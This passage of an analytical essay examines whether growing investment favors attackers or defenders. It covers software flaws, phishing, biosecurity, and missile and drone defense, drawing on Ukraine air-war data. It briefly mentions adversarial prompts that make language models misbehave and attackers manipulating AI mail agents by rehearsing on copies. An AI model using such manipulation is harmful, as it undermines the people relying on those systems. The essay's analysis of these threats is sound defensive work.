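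Adding rounds is harmless if the set of flaws stays the same. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved this in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* for attacks on AI systems, where a "flaw" may be a prompt that gets a language model to misbehave. They assume that the defender has at least a fixed chance, *ε*, of noticing each unrepaired attack in every round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. The probability that any of *N* attacks is still open after *t* rounds is then at most *N* × (1 − *ε*)^*t*, which shrinks toward zero as *t* grows. With 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance per round, about 1,150 rounds are enough for 99 percent confidence that none remain.

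The result changes if the set of attacks keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender will still cover each attack eventually, but may never have covered all of them at once. An attacker who needs only one opening can keep finding new ones forever. This can't happen in the zero-day model, which assumes that no new flaws appear, but most widely used software changes all the time.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that keep arriving while both sides search for them and the defender works through a queue of patches. In this model, the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw first is the attacker's discovery rate divided by the sum of the attacker's and defender's rates. Doubling both rates doesn't change this chance, so the race to find a flaw first shows neither offensive nor defensive scaling.

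What happens next depends on how quickly other attackers pile in. In the main version of the model, those already exploiting a flaw attract more. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' numbers grow more slowly than the defender's rate of discovery, and also more slowly than the margin by which patching outpaces the arrival of flaws. In a numerical example, Cosandal and colleagues multiplied the AI capabilities of both sides by the same factor. Patching kept up, discovery didn't, and the expected number of exploits became infinite. (The average is infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attacks.)

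That is a counterexample to the idea that growth on both sides must eventually help defenders, although it assumes that the number of attackers grows without limit. Cosandal and colleagues also studied a version in which interest in a flaw fades over time, and in that version the average can't become infinite. Garfinkel and Dafoe's guess about extra rounds seems right when the set of flaws is fixed and repairs last, but unreliable for software that keeps acquiring new flaws.

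### Rescorla's case against hunting for flaws

Years before the zero-day model, Eric Rescorla doubted that defensive bug-hunting achieves much. His 2005 journal article, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, starts with a well-meaning researcher who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it independently. If the researcher reports it, the software's maker releases a patch, and attackers learn about the flaw at the same time as everyone else. Many users take months to install patches, so publication leads to break-ins that might otherwise never have happened.

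Let *p* be the probability that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. Let *C*pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow publication, and *C*priv the extra cost of the period in which attackers exploit a flaw secretly. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If the two costs are equal, for example, *p* has to be more than one half.

Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in more or less random order. The chance *p* that someone rediscovers a particular flaw is then at most the share of existing flaws that anyone ever finds. In a public database of flaws in widely used programs, he looked for signs that discoveries slow down as a program ages, which would suggest that the supply is running out. He found too little evidence of a slowdown to rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the supply is practically endless, *p* is close to zero and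 publishing a flaw does net harm. Rescorla recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to faster patching and better recovery from attacks, but conceded that the poor data allowed only limited confidence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe took from this the claim that defensive searching barely reduces an attacker's supply of zero-days, so growth in investment on both sides would strongly favor the attacker. They regarded their own model as consistent with Rescorla's analysis at low levels of investment. The formula shows why. Each flaw the defender finds removes, on average, *A*/*N* of a zero-day from the attacker's supply, because that is the chance that the attacker had found it too. If there are 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds ten, ten more finds by the defender remove only a tenth of a zero-day, but they remove nine if the attacker finds 900.

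Rescorla's bound on rediscovery is the same kind of fraction, so this part of the argument describes the left-hand end of the curve. There, the value of defensive searching depends on how much attackers find, and it rises as they get better at finding flaws. Whether anyone reaches the right-hand end depends on how many flaws there are. Early estimates were unreliable. Ozment notes in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that later work found flaws in the OpenBSD operating system were being depleted more slowly than the paper had predicted.

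In a mailing-list exchange in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected to the assumption of random order. He wrote that long experience pointed to a strong correlation between the bugs one person finds and those that others are likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. If Simon was right, each defensive find is worth more than *A*/*N*, because attackers would probably have found the same flaw.

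The curve can't account for one part of Rescorla's argument. In the zero-day model, a flaw disappears when the defender finds it, but in Rescorla's account, announcing the flaw sets off the largest wave of attacks. A defender could therefore find every flaw, leave the attacker with no zero-days, and still suffer many break-ins through publicly known flaws.

Rescorla also limited the argument to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw. Research into automatic discovery, he wrote, might well be worthwhile.

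### Forecasts for automated discovery

When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote their December 2019 article, automatic discovery of software flaws had begun to look promising, although manual testers still found flaws that the tools missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which machines found, patched and exploited flaws without human help.

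In the model, better tools count as more investment, so they should help attackers first and defenders later, other things being equal. But Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that highly optimized tools may tend to find the same flaws as one another, whereas people search in their own haphazard ways. A larger overlap favors the defender and could even cancel the attackers' early gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-run effect was ambiguous, and suggested weighing the two influences using data on how much the flaws found by different tools overlap.

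They were more confident about the long run. If tools let defenders find "significant majorities" of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than new ones appear, the picture "would seem to decisively favor defense". They were right to include the condition about new flaws, which fills the biggest gap in the simple formula. But finding a significant majority seems too weak a requirement, since if a defender finds 990 of 1,000 flaws, an equally diligent attacker can still find about ten that the defender missed.

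They cited the security expert Bruce Schneier to support the plausibility of this long-run outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2018) argued that defense was in a worse position than attack because it depended more on people, who are slow and bad at analyzing large amounts of data. He argued that AI could bring defense up to par with offense as computers took over human tasks. He wrote that AI might help both sides discover new flaws, but he didn't predict that defenders would find all of them.

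Schneier made that stronger prediction in December 2018, in *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities*. Schneier imagined that in a decade or so, tools that find flaws would be part of every compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Developers would fix vulnerabilities before release, and software vulnerabilities would become a thing of the past. Schneier was willing to bet on this future but expected "a dangerous ride" before then. Attackers would first use the new tools on existing software and find hundreds or thousands of flaws. Defenders could use the same tools, but many internet-connected devices have no engineers to write patches for them and no way to install them.

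Schneier's forecast has the same order of events as OD-scaling, but the mechanism is partly different. In the zero-day model, defenders win by searching a finished product as thoroughly as attackers do, whereas Schneier expects developers to search before attackers have the product. That lowers *N* for new software, and defenders don't have to race attackers to find those flaws. It doesn't help with software already in use, where defenders have to find the flaws and also get the patches installed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse*, written after AI tools had begun finding long-hidden flaws for defenders, makes a similar distinction. It expects AI to reduce the number of flaws in new software over time, but says that for now AI changes the contest only for defenders who can handle what the tools find and ship the fixes.

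## Four conditions under which defense wins in the end

The invasion and zero-day models describe very different conflicts, but both produce a curve that rises and then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe explained this similarity with a more general model that includes both as special cases.

The general model starts with an attack surface, the set of all points or routes by which an attacker can reach the target. Each side covers each point to some degree, up to a maximum, and an investment function determines this coverage from the side's total investment. A local contest success function gives the attacker's success at each point, and an aggregation function combines these local results into the success of the whole attack.

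| Part of the general model | Invasion | Search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | *N* points along the front | *N* flaws in the program |
| Coverage of a point | Soldiers there, up to *M* | 1 if that side has found the flaw, 0 if not |
| Defender's investment function | Equal numbers at every point | A random set of flaws |
| Attacker's investment function | As many points as possible, filled to the maximum | A random set, independent of the defender's |
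| Local result | Attackers minus *B* × defenders, or zero if that is negative | 1 if only the attacker has found the flaw, otherwise 0 |
| Aggregation function | Sum | Sum |

### The conditions and the proof

Garfinkel and Dafoe identified four properties that the two models share:

- **Local defense superiority.** The attacker achieves approximately nothing at any point that the defender covers fully.
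- **Defensive saturation.** Above some level of investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to achieve a significant result at one or more points, because it has covered them much better than the defender has.
- **Aggregative success.** If the attacker achieves approximately nothing at every point, the whole attack achieves approximately nothing. If the attacker achieves a significant result at even one point, so does the whole attack.

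Together these give OD-scaling, and the proof is short. Fix the ratio between the two investments and let both grow from zero.

1. When nobody invests anything, the attacker achieves nothing.
2. At some higher level, gap exploitation gives the attacker a significant result at one point or more. By aggregative success, the whole attack then has a significant result, so the curve has risen.
3. At a higher level still, the defender has saturated the attack surface. By local defense superiority, the attacker achieves approximately nothing at any point, and by aggregative success the whole attack achieves approximately nothing. The curve has fallen back toward zero and stays there.

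The last step holds for any ratio of investments, because a fully covered point resists even the strongest possible attack. An attacker who invests heavily therefore ends up gaining no more than one who invests little.

Both earlier models meet the conditions. In the invasion model, the attacker can't fit enough soldiers at a fully defended point to clear it, and the gaps come from surprise. In the zero-day model, local defense superiority is an assumption, and the gaps come from chance, because two independent searches rarely find exactly the same flaws. Equal searches that find flaws in the same order leave no gaps, so they produce no early rise.

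### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't show where the curve turns. In the worked example of the invasion model, the attack fails completely at size 5, although the defender doesn't saturate the front until size 10. Changing the aggregation function can also move the turning point a long way, for example when the attacker needs only one zero-day instead of as many as possible. The four conditions hold in both cases.

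The proof also does not guarantee that the curve has only one peak. The curve could rise and fall several times between zero and saturation, as the invasion curve does when army sizes are not whole numbers.

The conditions are sufficient for OD-scaling but not necessary. In the zero-day model with diminishing returns, the defender never saturates at any finite level of effort, yet the curve still rises and then falls. A conflict that doesn't meet one of the conditions may therefore still show OD-scaling, but establishing this would require a separate argument.

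Garfinkel and Dafoe used the conditions to argue that missile defense probably lacks defensive saturation and that defense against drone swarms might achieve it. They left several other cases for future work, including phishing and attacks with pathogens.

### Phishing

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal a password or open a harmful file. If the attack surface is an organization's staff, the defender covers each person by training them and filtering their mail. Defensive saturation seems achievable, since a company can train everyone it employs. Local defense superiority is harder to achieve because a trained employee can still make a mistake, whereas a patch closes the same flaw on every machine that installs it.

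Suppose that each person still has a 1 percent chance of falling for a well-made message after full training. An attacker who writes to 100 people has a 63 percent chance of fooling at least one of them, and an attacker who writes to 1,000 is almost certain to. Aggregative success therefore fails too, because the attacker's overall chance of success is well above zero even though the chance of fooling any one person is close to zero. Once everyone has had the training, spending more on it does little for the defender, while sending more messages still helps the attacker. On these assumptions, phishing shows offensive scaling at high levels of investment.

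Even after a user clicks a malicious link, most intruders have to get past several more defenses before they can do serious damage. If each of four independent barriers stops nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past all four, and a fifth such barrier offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, studied a contest of this kind in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025). He found that the chance of at least one breach was especially sensitive to how fast the defender detects intruders relative to how fast they get past each defense. A small change in that relative speed had as much effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks.

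Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack. Phishing, for example, has to wait for people to read and answer messages. But AI can increase the number of messages, which raises the chance that one succeeds.

Employers could also have AI agents read messages. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn lists removing human weak links as a possible benefit of AI. An organization can update an agent in ways it can't update an employee. But attackers can manipulate agents too, and they may be able to practice on a copy billions of times before trying the real one, which they can't do with a person.

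### Pathogens

Biology is a harder test. The attack surface can be defined as the set of agents an attacker might use, and the defender's coverage as vaccines and treatments. The gap exploitation condition is then easily met, because many agents have no good countermeasure. Local defense superiority is doubtful, because an effective countermeasure may not exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and points out that many viruses still have no cure.

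Giving the defender better AI does not necessarily solve this. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that repairing living things is harder than harming them, and that a treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies the same idea to a defender who has the better model, arguing that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In software, by contrast, a developer who finds a flaw often knows roughly what to change.

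Defensive saturation is also doubtful because the list of agents has no clear end. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, although the virus infects bacteria, not people. Countermeasure research also leaves much of the list uncovered. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) reports that most investment in generative AI for designing treatments has gone to drug companies and biotechnology startups, and that little work addresses the rare, fast-evolving or engineered pathogens that matter most for biodefense.

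#### Recent assessments

At RAND, Aveggio and colleagues examined the balance in biology in August 2025 and concluded that it currently favors offense. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of their work, lists four advantages for the attacker:

- Pathogens spread faster than anyone can develop, test and distribute a vaccine.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response systems cost billions.
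- The attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant, while the defender has to prepare for all of them.
- The attacker can fail many times and try again, while a single failure by the defender could be catastrophic.

The defender's one advantage is better access to money, laboratories and open science, and that could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

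These are reasons to think that attack is easier than defense now. They are weaker evidence about scaling, because a conflict can favor the attacker now and still shift toward defense as both sides invest more. The breadth of the threat is most relevant to scaling, since it determines how far away saturation is.

It is also unclear how much AI has increased attackers' capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But they report substantial uncertainty about how this affects real risk, since an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

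Defenders gain from the same progress. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to speed up the design of countermeasures and detect unusual disease patterns in scattered health data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that AI can help plan wastewater monitoring networks and identify worrying mutations before they become common, but warns that these systems depend on incomplete reference databases and uneven surveillance. An outbreak that starts where nobody is sampling would be a gap in the model's sense.

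#### Covering routes instead of agents

Defense looks more promising if the attack surface is the set of routes by which a disease spreads, rather than the list of possible pathogens. An indoor air filter works against an airborne pathogen even if no one has seen it before. Bengio and colleagues include reduced indoor transmission and broad-spectrum antivirals among the measures that could probably lower biological risk at least partially. There are many buildings to protect, but their number doesn't grow when someone invents a new pathogen.

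The defender also doesn't need to cover every route. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters, masks and other measures cut transmission by more than two thirds, each person infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Some attacks would still infect people, and those early cases are a real loss, but they would not grow into a pandemic. If an attack succeeds only by causing a pandemic, defense could win well short of saturation. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that harms people without spreading between them.

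Another approach is to limit what attackers can invest. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra of RAND proposes tiered access to biological data, so that legitimate scientists are the main users of the datasets most open to misuse. Such limits would keep attackers from increasing their investment, at some risk of slowing research.

### One round and fixed roles

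Like the zero-day model, the general model has only one round, so it can't represent reinforcements or successive waves of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, and this seems right for software when the set of flaws is fixed and repairs last.

Whether their guess holds elsewhere depends largely on how completely a covered point resists attack. Repeating an attack that always fails changes nothing, but if each attempt has a small chance of success, a patient attacker will probably get through, just as writing to more employees helps the attacker in the phishing example. However, Lohn notes that more attempts also mean more chances of discovery, after which defenders can trace the attacks, disrupt the attacker's infrastructure and share what they learned.

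The order of events also matters. In ground war, time can favor the defender, who can move reserves toward a breakthrough. In a pandemic, time favors the attacker while the pathogen spreads faster than the countermeasure. A one-round model gives the same result whether a vaccine arrives before an outbreak or a year into it.

The model also fixes who attacks and who defends. That suits bioterrorism or ransomware, but rival states can choose either role. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on AI and biotechnology risks, illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Countryland and Nationplace. Countryland would have to spend three times as much on an attack as Nationplace spends on defense. Nationplace could attack for a sixth of what Countryland would need for its defense. Multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives 1:2, so offense has the overall advantage and both countries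 have some reason to strike first, even though Countryland would be attacking at a disadvantage. Seeing this requires considering the OD-scaling curves for both directions together, along with each country's position on them.

### When AI changes the contest

A larger objection is that Garfinkel and Dafoe hold the contest fixed while investment grows, whereas AI is changing both. Lohn's list of 44 possible effects of AI on cyber conflict gives an idea of how much this leaves out. Lohn collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage in cyberspace, nine for an offensive one, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each. The table sorts some of the effects by the part of the general model they would change.

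| What AI changes | Examples from Lohn's list |
|---|---|
| The amount each side invests | More attacks, more defenses, more vulnerabilities found, more alerts inspected |
| The attack surface | More code and services to protect, AI models as new targets, more systems isolated from the internet |
| How investment becomes coverage | Less capable AI for attackers than for defenders during an intrusion |
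| The local contests | AI components that are easy to manipulate, more use of flaws that are hard to patch |
| How local results add up | Loss of manual controls that would limit the damage, an internet that depends on fewer central nodes |
| Whether anyone attacks | Easier false-flag operations, pressure to use a vulnerability before someone else finds it |

Only about a third of the 44 effects amount to more investment in an unchanged contest, although the sorting is partly a matter of judgment. Lohn concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense, and described the individual assessments as preliminary and uncertain. The list doesn't show how large each effect is, so pure scaling could still dominate if finding vulnerabilities matters more than the other 43 effects combined.

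Growth in the attack surface may be the most serious of these changes for OD-scaling. Suppose AI-written code makes the number of flaws grow in proportion to the effort both sides put into finding them. With ten flaws and three units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 2.1 zero-days. With 20 flaws and six units it expects 4.2, and with 40 flaws and 12 units, 8.4. Each side finds 30 percent of the flaws every time, so the defender gets no closer to saturation and the attacker's supply of zero-days grows with investment.

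AI may also change the cost of coverage. Withers lists the rising cost of running the most capable models among the developments that may favor attackers. This would make saturation expensive, because the defender has to pay to protect every point while an attacker can spend its whole budget on one. Lohn describes an advantage for defenders. A defender can connect its network to powerful computers, but an intruder inside that network must use small models or send data out and risk detection. The defender loses this advantage when the attacker can work outside the network, for example by searching open-source software for flaws.

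AI may strengthen local defense superiority by making it practical to prove mathematically that more software is secure. Lohn notes that even a superhuman attacker could not break proven software directly. The attacker would have to target the assumptions behind the proof, such as the reliability of the hardware, and the defender could concentrate on protecting those.

Garfinkel and Dafoe accepted that technology keeps changing the contest and that this can obscure the effects of growing investment. In their December 2019 article, they argued that quantity is still the more predictable part.

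The four conditions support this reply because they still hold after many changes to the contest. For example, a weapon that raises the breakthrough ratio moves the turning point of an invasion but doesn't remove it. So a forecaster who expects OD-scaling doesn't have to predict every such change. The forecast fails if AI adds points to the attack surface as fast as defenders can cover them, or fills it with components that nobody knows how to secure.

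## Missiles, drones and autonomous weapons

Missile defense is the one case in which Garfinkel and Dafoe expected their pattern to fail. They thought more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker, with no later turn toward defense. They found such a turn plausible for drone swarms, though far from certain. In 2019 they called swarm attacks speculative because the only military swarms they knew to be in development were unarmed. Since then, Russia's air war against Ukraine has produced data on thousands of attacking drones a month.

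### The missile formula

Their example is a warship that defends itself only with surface-to-air missiles. The attack surface is the set of paths along which a missile could reach the ship. The defender covers a path by putting an interceptor on it, a missile that destroys the incoming one. Garfinkel and Dafoe borrowed a simple one-round model from Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, in which the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender spreads *D* interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its own target with probability *P* and never hits anything else. Each missile that survives hits the ship with probability *Q*. Then

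expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

The last term is the chance that every interceptor assigned to a missile misses it. If *P* is 0.5 and each missile faces two interceptors, that chance is 25 percent. With *Q* equal to 1, an attack by 10 missiles produces 2.5 hits on average, and an attack by 100 produces 25, even though the defender fires ten times as many interceptors against the larger attack.

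At a fixed ratio, the share of missiles that gets through stays the same, so the expected number of hits rises in proportion to the number of missiles. The chance that the ship takes at least one hit also rises, from 25 percent against one missile to 94 percent against ten, and is close to certain against 100.

A defender who wants to hold the damage constant has to grow faster than the attacker. This is what it takes to keep the expected number of hits below one when *P* is 0.5:

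| Missiles | Interceptors per missile | Interceptors in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Each time the attack doubles, the defender needs roughly one more interceptor per missile. A rich defender could afford that for a while, so an attacker who scales up doesn't always win. Better interceptors also help. Raising *P* from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the hits from 100 missiles from 25 to nine, but this improves each interceptor's odds rather than adding more interceptors.

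The missile case meets three of the four conditions for OD-scaling. Interception stops a missile completely, interceptors sometimes miss and so leave gaps, and the ship is safe if every missile fails. The fourth condition, defensive saturation, is doubtful. The defender would have to fill the air around the ship with so many interceptors that every possible path ran into one. The formula would then no longer apply, because a miss by one interceptor would not leave a path open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that this could happen even with an unlimited supply of interceptors, because they would obstruct and destroy one another. A real ship can also store and launch only a limited number.

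### Why drone swarms might differ

In the swarm scenario, an attacker sends many cheap drones toward a target to damage it at close range. Garfinkel and Dafoe cited an example by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, in which millions of drones attack an aircraft carrier and its escorts. A large swarm can come from many directions, divide the defenders' attention and use up their ammunition, and it costs far less than a warship.

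If the defender responds with its own swarm, the contest resembles missile defense, with one drone sent against another. But Garfinkel and Dafoe thought saturation might be possible because drones, unlike missile interceptors, can hover in a fixed region, coordinate their movements closely, and take on several attackers one after another.

A small extension of the missile formula shows how much the last two could matter. Suppose 200 defending drones meet 100 attackers, two to each attacker. Each attempt to destroy an attacker succeeds half the time, and the defenders survive to try again. After one pass, 25 attackers remain on average. If the defenders then spread out evenly over those 25, each attacker faces eight defenders, and about 0.1 attackers remain after the second pass. At the same two-to-one ratio, the number left after two passes grows in proportion to the size of the attack, so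 a million attackers would be reduced to almost 1,000. A third pass would put some 2,000 defenders on each remaining attacker and leave practically none.

On these assumptions, the number of passes matters more than the size of the swarms. The attacker's speed is therefore important, because a faster drone leaves defenders time for fewer passes. The assumption that defenders survive is also a strong one, because a drone that rams its target can't make another attempt.

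The argument applies only to conflicts in which a counter-swarm is the main defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledged in a footnote that their result matters less if guns or weapons that deny a whole area turn out to be more important. A jammer or a microwave weapon can affect many drones at once, so defenders don't need one for each drone.

### Russian drones over Ukraine

Russia first used Shaheds, Iranian-designed one-way attack drones, in September 2022, and launched only a handful that month. By the second half of 2025 it was launching 5,000 to 6,000 a month, according to bne IntelliNews' *What is Russia targeting with its missiles?*, which draws on research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Russia's coordinated attacks, or salvos, also grew larger and more frequent. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* puts the average salvo at about 100 missiles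 and drones in 2022 and nearly 300 in 2025. *Russia's Massed Strikes*, by Jensen and Atalan, puts the 2025 average at nearly 370, with a salvo every eight days, up from about one a month.

Ukraine stopped a larger share of the weapons Russia launched, but more got through. Between September 2022 and September 2024, Ukraine intercepted an average of 83.5 percent a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing Russian Firepower Strikes in Ukraine*. Russia launched about 25 weapons on a typical day, so roughly four got through. In May 2026, Russia launched an average of 242 long-range drones a day and Ukraine stopped 91.5 percent of them, according to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*. The share that got through had roughly halved, but the number had risen to about 20 a day. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different mixes of weapons, but that difference alone is unlikely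 to explain a fivefold increase.

The number of drones that got through Ukraine's defenses also fell over a shorter period. Welsch counted 1,077 drones that Ukraine failed to intercept in October 2025 and 634 in May 2026, even though the May attacks used 7,503 drones, more than in any earlier month of the war. If the defenses had missed 11 percent in May, as they did in April, about 825 drones would have got through.

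The drones that got through also hit less often. The number of locations struck fell from 979 in October to 458 in May, or from about 91 percent to 72 percent of the number of drones that got through. This corresponds roughly to a fall in *Q*, the chance that a surviving missile hits.

Welsch attributes the higher interception rate to better coordination and to interceptor drones, small aircraft that Ukraine developed to hunt Shaheds. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March 2026, and that by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Ukraine has also ordered 8,000 Octopus-100 interceptors, which are meant to work despite jamming. The defense ministry aims to stop 95 percent of drones. At the May level of attack, each extra percentage point means about 75 more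 interceptions a month.

The number of drones getting through rose for three years and then fell while both sides were still expanding, but this does not by itself show OD-scaling. The defender was improving its weapons and coordination during the months of the fall, and may also have been adding interceptors faster than Russia added drones. The missile formula predicts fewer hits in either case. The fall would show scaling only if it came from growth at a constant ratio with similar weapons.

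Large salvos show the effect of scale alone more clearly, because weapons change little from one week to the next. On June 2, 2026, during an attack that included 73 missiles, Ukraine stopped 92 percent of the drones. Welsch concludes that saturation attacks have had no more success than smaller, dispersed ones. The missile formula predicts the same result at a constant ratio, if "success" means the share of weapons that get through. If defenders stop 92 percent of drones, eight get through in an attack of 100 and 72 in an attack of 900.

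Decoys make these numbers harder to compare. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, but only 3,065 were strike drones, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). The rest served their purpose if they drew fire. Suppose 60 armed drones face 180 interceptors, each with a 0.5 probability of destroying its target. The defender can fire three interceptors at each drone, and an average of 7.5 drones get through. If the attacker adds 30 decoys that the defender can't tell from armed drones, the defender has only two interceptors for each target, and an average of 15 armed drones get through. The overall interception rate falls from 87.5 to 75 percent, but the number of armed drones that get through doubles.

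### Jet-powered drones

Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered Shaheds in June 2026. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi counted about 350 that month and 1,500 in July. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026), the drones fly at around 400 km/h, which leaves defenders less time to detect and intercept them. At that speed, a drone covers 100 kilometers in 15 minutes.

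The following table shows how the totals changed. The April and May figures come from Welsch, the June figures from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII*, and the October figures from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. The November figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, in which Owl Insight (2026) added up the air force's daily reports.

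| Month in 2026 | Drones launched | Share stopped | Number that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about 6,600 | 89% | 722 |
| May | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 |
| June | 5,744 | 90% | about 570 |
| October | 6,473 | 75% | 1,614 |
| November | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 |

These counts aren't exactly comparable, because the October figure covers only Shaheds, the others include some decoys, and Owl Insight concentrates on attacks at night. Even so, Russia launched fewer drones in the autumn than in May and got far more of them through.

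Nearly all of the change came from the jet Shaheds. In October Ukraine stopped 66 percent of them and 89 percent of the conventional ones. Those rates imply that Russia launched about 3,900 jets and that roughly 1,300 got through, while fewer than 300 conventional drones did. In November Ukraine stopped 73 percent of the jets and 89 percent of everything else. In one week late that month, the rates were 77 and 91 percent (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*), so Ukraine seems to be catching up again.

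Ukraine's air defenses were about as effective against conventional drones in the autumn as they had been against all drones in the spring. New jet-powered drones changed the result within a few months, and Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi say that Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate them. Quantitative change may be easier to predict, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argued, but qualitative change has had the larger effect in this air war.

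### Guns, jammers and interceptors

Ukraine uses several kinds of air defense rather than relying on counter-swarms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists fighters and army aircraft, surface-to-air missiles, mobile fire groups, drone operators and electronic warfare. Regional authorities are also paying for radars and automated gun turrets. The interception rates cover all these defenses combined, so they can't be used as the success rate of a single interceptor drone or as a value for *P*.

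The mix of defenses affects scaling because each kind has a different limit. Missiles and interceptor drones are used up, a gun can engage only a limited number of targets before they fly past, and a jammer works on everything in range until the attacker finds a way around it. CSIS recommends adding high-energy lasers and high-power microwaves, along with more low-cost interceptors. Weapons that don't use up an interceptor for each target would break the link between *A* and *D* in the formula, and could make saturation achievable around a small site.

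Costs are harder to estimate. The blog post *Defense vs Offense Costs* cites a CSIS report that found that defensive systems cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones, with interceptor prices falling for a time and then jumping when a new threat requires a better interceptor. If an interceptor costs twice as much as a missile, equal budgets buy half as many interceptors as missiles. With *P* at 0.5, 50 interceptors stop 25 of 100 missiles and 75 get through. Cheap interceptor drones are an attempt to avoid this disadvantage. The jets are an example of a new threat that can raise the price, because Ukraine now has to develop, mass-produce and deploy a new generation of interceptors to catch them.

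### Ballistic missiles and the war on Iran

Ballistic missiles resemble the warship example much more than slow drones do. They arrive very fast, and Ukraine needs scarce, sophisticated interceptors, such as the PAC-3 missile of the American Patriot system, to stop them.

Ukraine now intercepts only a small share of Russia's ballistic missiles. Russia increased its ballistic launches by more than 700 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the share that Ukraine intercepted fell by 36 percent, according to CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*. CSIS puts the interception rate in 2026 at 10.2 percent. Welsch's figures are higher, at 17 percent for April and 26 percent for May. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8 percent, from September to November.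 That means about 300 got through.

A shortage of interceptors is a likely cause. Welsch writes that the 2026 war between the United States and Iran used up a large share of the world's available ballistic missile interceptors. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which helps publish the same monitor, notes that Ukraine's interception rate fell from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in April, and says the drop is probably linked to the Iran war. Ukraine was already short of interceptors in January, when it stopped only about one missile in three, cruise missiles included. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Bombardment Exploits Ukraine Air Defense Ammo Shortages* attributed this to a lack of ammunition.

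When interceptors are scarcer than missiles, the defender can't assign even one to each. With 40 interceptors and *P* at 0.5, it stops 20 of 100 missiles. If the attacker doubles its salvo and the defender can't respond, it still stops 20, so the interception rate falls from 20 percent to 10 percent and every additional missile gets through. This example changes the ratio between the two sides, so it is little guide to what would happen if both could grow together. But one side's production can grow without the other's growing, especially when the defender depends on stocks that its allies need for another war.

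Ballistic and cruise missiles, whose warheads weigh 400 to 500 kilograms, also show why the number of weapons that get through is an incomplete measure of harm. Fewer drones got through in May 2026 than in April, but the total explosive load that got through rose from 44 to 60 tonnes because Russia used more of these heavy missiles. Civilian casualties that month were the highest in four years, with at least 274 people killed and 1,763 injured.

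### A whole country to defend

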